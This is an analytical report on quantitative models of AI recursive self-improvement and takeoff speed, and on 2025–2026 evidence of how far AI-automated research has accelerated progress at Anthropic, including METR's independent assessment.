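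The first range comes mostly from five AI researchers' estimates of how much the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this mean to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of faster progress separately, the total was 28-fold.

The range for r already includes a reduction for the computing power that experiments need, so the threshold is still 1. This reduction assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing power, which means that adding labour can speed up research without limit.

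After each doubling of the software level, the program works out how long the next one takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so the next doubling takes less time. The program also lowers r by a fixed amount after each doubling, so r reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden ran the program many times, drawing values at random from their ranges.

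| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

The recent pace of AI progress reflects both more chips and better software. At that pace, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from ChatGPT to o3. Davidson and Houlden don't expect thirty years of progress in one year unless AI research produces a fundamentally new approach.

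These forecasts fall between Bostrom, who thought a transition to superintelligence could plausibly take days or weeks, and sceptics such as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubted that a software explosion would bring more than a tenfold improvement.

### Changing r from 1.2 to 0.8

The doubling-time formula can show how much r matters. This example uses a ceiling of ten orders of magnitude, or about 33 doublings, and a p of 0.3. With that p, 900 times the labour makes research about eight times as fast, which matches the median speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, so at eight times the speed the first doubling takes about 11 days.

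The table gives the time needed for each improvement. In the two middle columns r is constant, and in the last two it falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, as in the simulation.

| Improvement in software | r stays at 1.2 | r stays at 0.8 | r falls from 1.2 | r falls from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 3.2 months | 4.8 months | 3.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Millionfold | 5.5 months | 13 months | 8.7 months | 3.3 years |
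| Billionfold | 7.1 months | 2.2 years | 14 years | about 3,000 years |
| Infinite | 11 months | never | never | never |

With a constant r of 0.8 instead of 1.2, the explosion becomes a speed-up that gradually fades, but the first thousandfold improvement takes only about seven weeks longer.

If r declines towards a ceiling, the speed-up fades in both cases. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 between the fifth and sixth doubling, by which time the doubling time has shrunk by only 11 percent. With typical values from Davidson and Houlden's ranges, almost all of the extra speed therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump, and recursive improvement adds very little.

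Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their rule for lowering r is very specific and could be too harsh or too generous. If r stayed at 1.2 until just below the ceiling, software would improve a billionfold in about seven months instead of 14 years.

The assumed doubling time of three months is also doubtful. Davidson and Houlden say elsewhere in the paper that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year and that software contributed half of this, which implies that software doubled about every seven months. With that doubling time, all the durations in the table would be about 2.4 times as long.

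### Coding first, then research judgement

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to forecast when AI will reach particular milestones. The model starts from today's AI and divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it automates research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. In the third, fully automated research leads to superintelligence, which the model defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

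Because of this order, automating coding won't necessarily cause an immediate explosion. A company with unlimited AI programmers can prepare experiments faster, but it still has to decide which ones to run on its limited chips. In the last stage, progress can keep accelerating if AI's research taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast that full automation of coding would come about three to five years later than in its *AI 2027* models. Much of the delay came from expecting AI to speed up research less before that point. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on how much partial automation speeds up research. Davidson and Houlden's main simulation leaves out this effect because it starts after full automation. They estimate about a 20 percent chance that an explosion would be faster than the median scenario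 in the research behind *AI 2027*.

### Loops that strengthen one another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that chips stay fixed. Their model, which Ord uses as his example, has several research sectors, and progress in one can make research in another more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research.

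For example, suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.9 percent, and the same is true of chips. Each sector's percentage growth rate would fall if it developed alone, because progress has to speed up by 1 percent to keep that rate constant. Now suppose a 1 percent improvement in either sector also speeds up progress in the other by 0.2 percent. If both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, so their growth rates rise, and together they can grow explosively even though neither could alone.

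Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, so the speed of automation is a crucial assumption. Growth could not become infinite if each improvement cycle took some minimum amount of time.

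Forethought had already estimated the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself, partly using unpublished mathematics by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. Its rough estimates were 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for producing more chips. An r below 1 for software would therefore rule out only the fastest of the three routes.

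### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if human labour and computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and they test for it by multiplying three numbers:

1. **Returns to research.** They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r is 1.
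2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect, so a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one more point on the index raises research effort.

The loop accelerates if the product is above 1. The first two numbers multiply to 6.5, so the third has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

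Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the third number, so they make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which gives a product of about 0.56.

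Each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about 48 percent, but at r = 1, effort would have to double to keep the same pace. The paper therefore concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

Different inputs could easily change that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5-fold a year for training at the largest scale to tenfold for all improvements together. They also cite a survey by METR in which technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times from AI, well below Anthropic's figure. The next table recalculates the product for some of these values and keeps everything else the same.

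| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Product if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | Product if AI makes them twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only one of the eight combinations passes the threshold, and it depends on the fourfold gain being accurate. Cunningham and colleagues think this gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies only to human labour, which is one part of the research effort. If labour makes up a third of that effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by about 59 percent, and the product falls to 0.19.

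However, 9 percent is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight, the recent effect would be about 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold. So the calculation is a reasonable argument that the loop was not self-sustaining over the whole period, but it is much weaker evidence about the newest models.

In a July 2026 note on METR's website (METR, 2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, described the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

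An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts, because Amdahl's law applies to training too. If AI can improve only the steps that use half the computing power, training gets at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to test and then waits for the rest to improve.

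*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold, using a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. When this number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. Self-improvement can cross this threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for instance because companies are buying more chips. Fast-rising benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of an explosion.

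### The models side by side

| Model | Value of r | Computing power | Ceiling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 65% chance that software alone accelerates | Grows | Software explosion lasts 2 to 3 orders of magnitude | Takeoff takes 2.9 years (0.8 to 12.5) |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2, after a correction for experiments | Fixed | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 60% chance of 3 years' progress in one year, 20% chance of 10 years' |
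| AI Futures Project, 2025 | No single value; depends on how fast research taste improves | Grows | Forecast runs as far as superintelligence | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in its earlier models |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Depends on the links between sectors | Grows with economic output | None that prevents an infinite result | Infinite growth within six years |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Fixed in the calculation | None in the calculation | Product of 0.56, below the threshold of 1 |

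The outcomes contradict one another less than they seem to. Four of the models forecast what will happen as AI takes over research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been while people still do much of the work. A product of 0.56 today is compatible either with an explosion after full automation or with the product never reaching 1.

### Guessed inputs

The most obvious criticism of such models is that they restate their authors' guesses in a more impressive form. For example, Davidson and Houlden give a 60 percent chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump. They spread r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, and 58 percent of that range lies above 1. If they had lowered both ends by a quarter, to 0.3 and 2.7, the chance would have been 45 percent. The evidence for r is not precise enough to choose between these two ranges.

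Davidson and Houlden raise this problem themselves under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" and tell readers not to trust the exact numbers. They defend only the broader conclusion that AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast for a year, and might be more than ten times as fast. The conclusion also held in two variants of the model, one in which the company uses some of its gains to shorten training runs and one in which AI takes over research gradually. They also published a tool that lets critics enter their own values.

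The variants test the model's structure but not the ranges, so they answer only part of the objection. The tool is more useful, because sceptics can use it to see which inputs they need to dispute. The table of improvement times shows that lowering r to 0.8 isn't enough to prevent a large burst of progress. At tenfold growth a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and software improvements still produce that in five and a half months, or about 13 months with the slower initial doubling time. To avoid a burst of this size, a sceptic has to reject the initial speed-up, for example by arguing that 900 times the labour would do little without more experiments. Bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection to this model than diminishing returns.

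### Efficiency in place of intelligence

Ord objects that models that treat A as computational efficiency describe growth in AI labour rather than intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he writes that this leaves "an important gap of actually modelling an intelligence explosion".

Davidson and Houlden bridge this gap by assuming that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years. They also adjust r to allow for AI getting smarter. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a capabilities index. The scale of any such index is partly arbitrary, but the product in their model doesn't depend on it. If Epoch doubled every score, a given improvement in efficiency would add twice as many points, each point would raise research effort by half as much, and the product would stay the same.

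This is a good answer to the problem of units, but it doesn't establish that a higher score means greater intelligence in general. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also consider a model that separates narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop, so the loop could accelerate while broad capabilities improve slowly.

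The dependence of algorithmic gains on scale is also a problem for the usual formula for capability, which multiplies efficiency by training compute. The formula implies that a tenfold gain in either has the same effect, which Cunningham and colleagues consider wrong. As an extreme alternative, they suppose that capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. If training compute stays at 100, capability rises with efficiency until efficiency also reaches 100, and then stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms get. Real algorithms probably fall between the two formulas. The closer they are to the second, the less we can learn from a simulation that holds chips fixed, even if its value for r is exactly right.

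The models also mostly leave out people's decisions to slow down. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks. Cunningham and colleagues point out that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The simulations are therefore better read as estimates of how fast AI could improve if companies tried to go as fast as possible.

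## Whether automated research has sped up AI progress so far

Most takeoff models describe a future in which AI does all the research. By 2026, AI was already doing a good deal of the research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which allows a partial test of recursive self-improvement. The test requires measuring separately how much of the work AI does, how much faster research goes, and whether that speed-up keeps growing. AI can do most of the work without making research much faster, and research can go twice as fast for years without an intelligence explosion.

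### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company counts the merged lines it can attribute to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the method misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated.

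The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that nobody has audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public (*Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*).

Even if AI writes a large share of the code, research may not speed up much, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before (Amdahl's law). If writing code takes up a fifth of a researcher's week, an AI that writes all of it lets the researcher do at most 1.25 times as much.

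In September, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

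Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Even an accurate rating could exaggerate the change, because a task would move up a level if Claude went from doing slightly less than most of it to slightly more.

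Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the index and concluded that Claude could lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. thezvi quotes this forecast with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The forecast assumes that the rest of the work is about as easy to automate as the first quarter of it, which is doubtful if AI takes over the easiest work first.

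### How much faster research goes

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

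This is impressive progress on a kind of work that AI companies do. But Anthropic warns that how much the code speeds up depends heavily on how inefficient it was originally, and that the speed-up doesn't represent a real-world gain in training speed. The goal is also fixed in advance and easy to check.

Claude has also done well at more open-ended work when there was a score to improve. Anthropic had Claude agents work on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

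Kirgis and colleagues' two tests had no such score. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Anthropic's own data point to the same weakness in judgement. The company asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion over the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

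In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of the most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

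These are weak measurements. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below fourfold. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

Even if each researcher were 12 times as productive, AI progress wouldn't be 12 times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that labour would have to speed up about 5 times to double the pace of progress, and cites a figure of around 8 from the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic had suggested a figure closer to 40. The table converts each estimate into a power law, so that a given percentage rise in labour speed always raises the pace of progress by the same percentage.

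| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Pace of progress if labour is 4 times as fast | 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 8 times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 40 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The staff's largest estimate is therefore compatible with anything from a modest speed-up to almost a tripling. A more direct approach is to look at how fast the models have improved.

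### The change of pace at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI assistance doubles the pace of progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled its pace. It had become less confident that the pace hadn't doubled, because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

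The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR read this version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

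METR also made its own estimate, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on unreleased models. They concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

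The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

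In an earlier analysis, moving the start of the faster trend by one model more than doubled the estimated speedup. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's calculations after the release of Mythos Preview. If the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed one model later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The article also suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model, in which case the jump might be temporary.

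METR's later data include three newer internal models, which makes a temporary jump less likely. METR is also confident that the change didn't come from training compute growing faster. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the change but can't explain why it has lasted.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the extra speed. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 2 times. Software progress would have sped up more than overall progress. If software and computing power each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing as before, the pace of software progress had to triple for the overall pace to double.

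Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid speeding up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

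METR took no payment from Anthropic, and according to thezvi, its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, hadn't either, and had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes METR's finding more credible than Anthropic's own claims, though it is still a single estimate covering one company.

Anthropic has since said it has met its threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company's stock-market filing of 10 November bases this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says the model hasn't met the threshold but calls this assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent, but the filing shouldn't count as a second measurement of a twofold speed-up.

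### Whether the speed-up is growing

On Epoch's index, a straight line corresponds to steady exponential growth in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points. If so, the increase in the index's growth from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year means that the doubling time fell from about three and a half months to just under two. An intelligence explosion would require the doubling time to keep falling.

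METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up can't show whether progress is still accelerating, because a method that compares the slopes of two straight lines gives a single speed-up either way. Suppose two companies start with the same score. One company's progress jumps to 28.8 points a year and stays there, while the other's starts at 15.5 points a year and climbs steadily to 42.1 by the end of the year. Their scores differ by only 3.3 points halfway through the year, and both have risen by 28.8 points by the end, when the second company is progressing almost 50% faster than the first.

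A difference that small is hard to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, gives Gemini 3 Pro's score a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. A year of such scores can show a large change in pace, but can't reliably show whether the pace has continued to change.

Some of METR's other evidence suggests that it might. The evaluators thought AI's contribution had grown over time, and they saw no sign of a serious shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas in the next twelve months. They weren't confident about this, since their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. Anthropic has reported that human code review became a bottleneck, much as it did at the software company He and colleagues studied.

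The best publicly released models show little acceleration over the same period. On Epoch's own index, the top score rose from about 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 14 to 15. METR could still be right, because Epoch's index tracks released models from all companies, while Anthropic's includes models that the public can't use. Other companies may also have gained less from AI assistance.

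Progress has also sped up before without much help from automated research. Epoch found that its index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This was almost a year before Claude wrote more than a few percent of Anthropic's code. A new training method can therefore cause a single lasting increase in the pace of progress. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

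In September 2026, Ramez Naam judged that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' first estimate implied that it had to be a little under twice as strong. Naam's judgment was more empirical than his argument from computational complexity, which would rule out any runaway. He wrote before METR published its findings, which make it harder to argue that the loop is very weak, at least at Anthropic.

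Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes nearly the opposite view. In September he argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote on 30 November that AI might soon be able to build its own successor but could not yet do so. Chan and colleagues also take rapid acceleration seriously, but their calculation of a tenfold increase in pace assumes full automation. Amodei's warning and this calculation could both be right even if progress is not yet exploding.

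### Why steady progress fits opposite explanations

If AI does more and more of the research while the public trend stays nearly straight, Jones's equation allows two explanations. A sceptic can say that diminishing returns are cancelling out the extra labour, and a proponent can say that people still do too much of the work for the loop to accelerate.

Consider a hypothetical case in which two companies each double their software level, A, every year. If r is 0.8 at the first company and 1.2 at the second, the first must increase its research labour 2.38-fold every year to maintain this pace, while the second needs a 1.78-fold increase. If each company gets exactly the labour it needs from a mixture of hiring and AI assistance, their charts of progress will be identical.

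Suppose both companies then automate all their research and stop adding computing power. Each doubling of A now doubles the labour, which is less than the first company needs, so its progress slows, but more than the second needs, so its progress accelerates. No one could have seen this difference in their earlier charts, even if both companies had reported the same rise in the share of work that AI does.

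The total growth of research labour, including the AI systems' contribution, would have revealed a speedup, but Anthropic's index doesn't measure it. The index counts a task that Claude leads equally whether it takes a tenth of the time it used to or just as long with less human effort.

Anthropic's twofold speed-up came while the company was also adding computing power, some of which researchers could use for experiments. The condition that r be above 1 applies to a loop that runs without added computing power. METR's estimate is therefore good evidence that AI can already speed up AI research considerably, but it doesn't show that the loop could keep accelerating by itself.

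More companies may soon publish data on their pace of progress. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, in late November OpenAI released a history of how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Such a record would help to date any change of pace, but estimating r from it would also require matching figures for computing power and research labour.

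Deliberate delays will complicate the comparison. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. If its progress slows in 2027, these delays could explain part of the slowdown, even if improvements are no harder to find.
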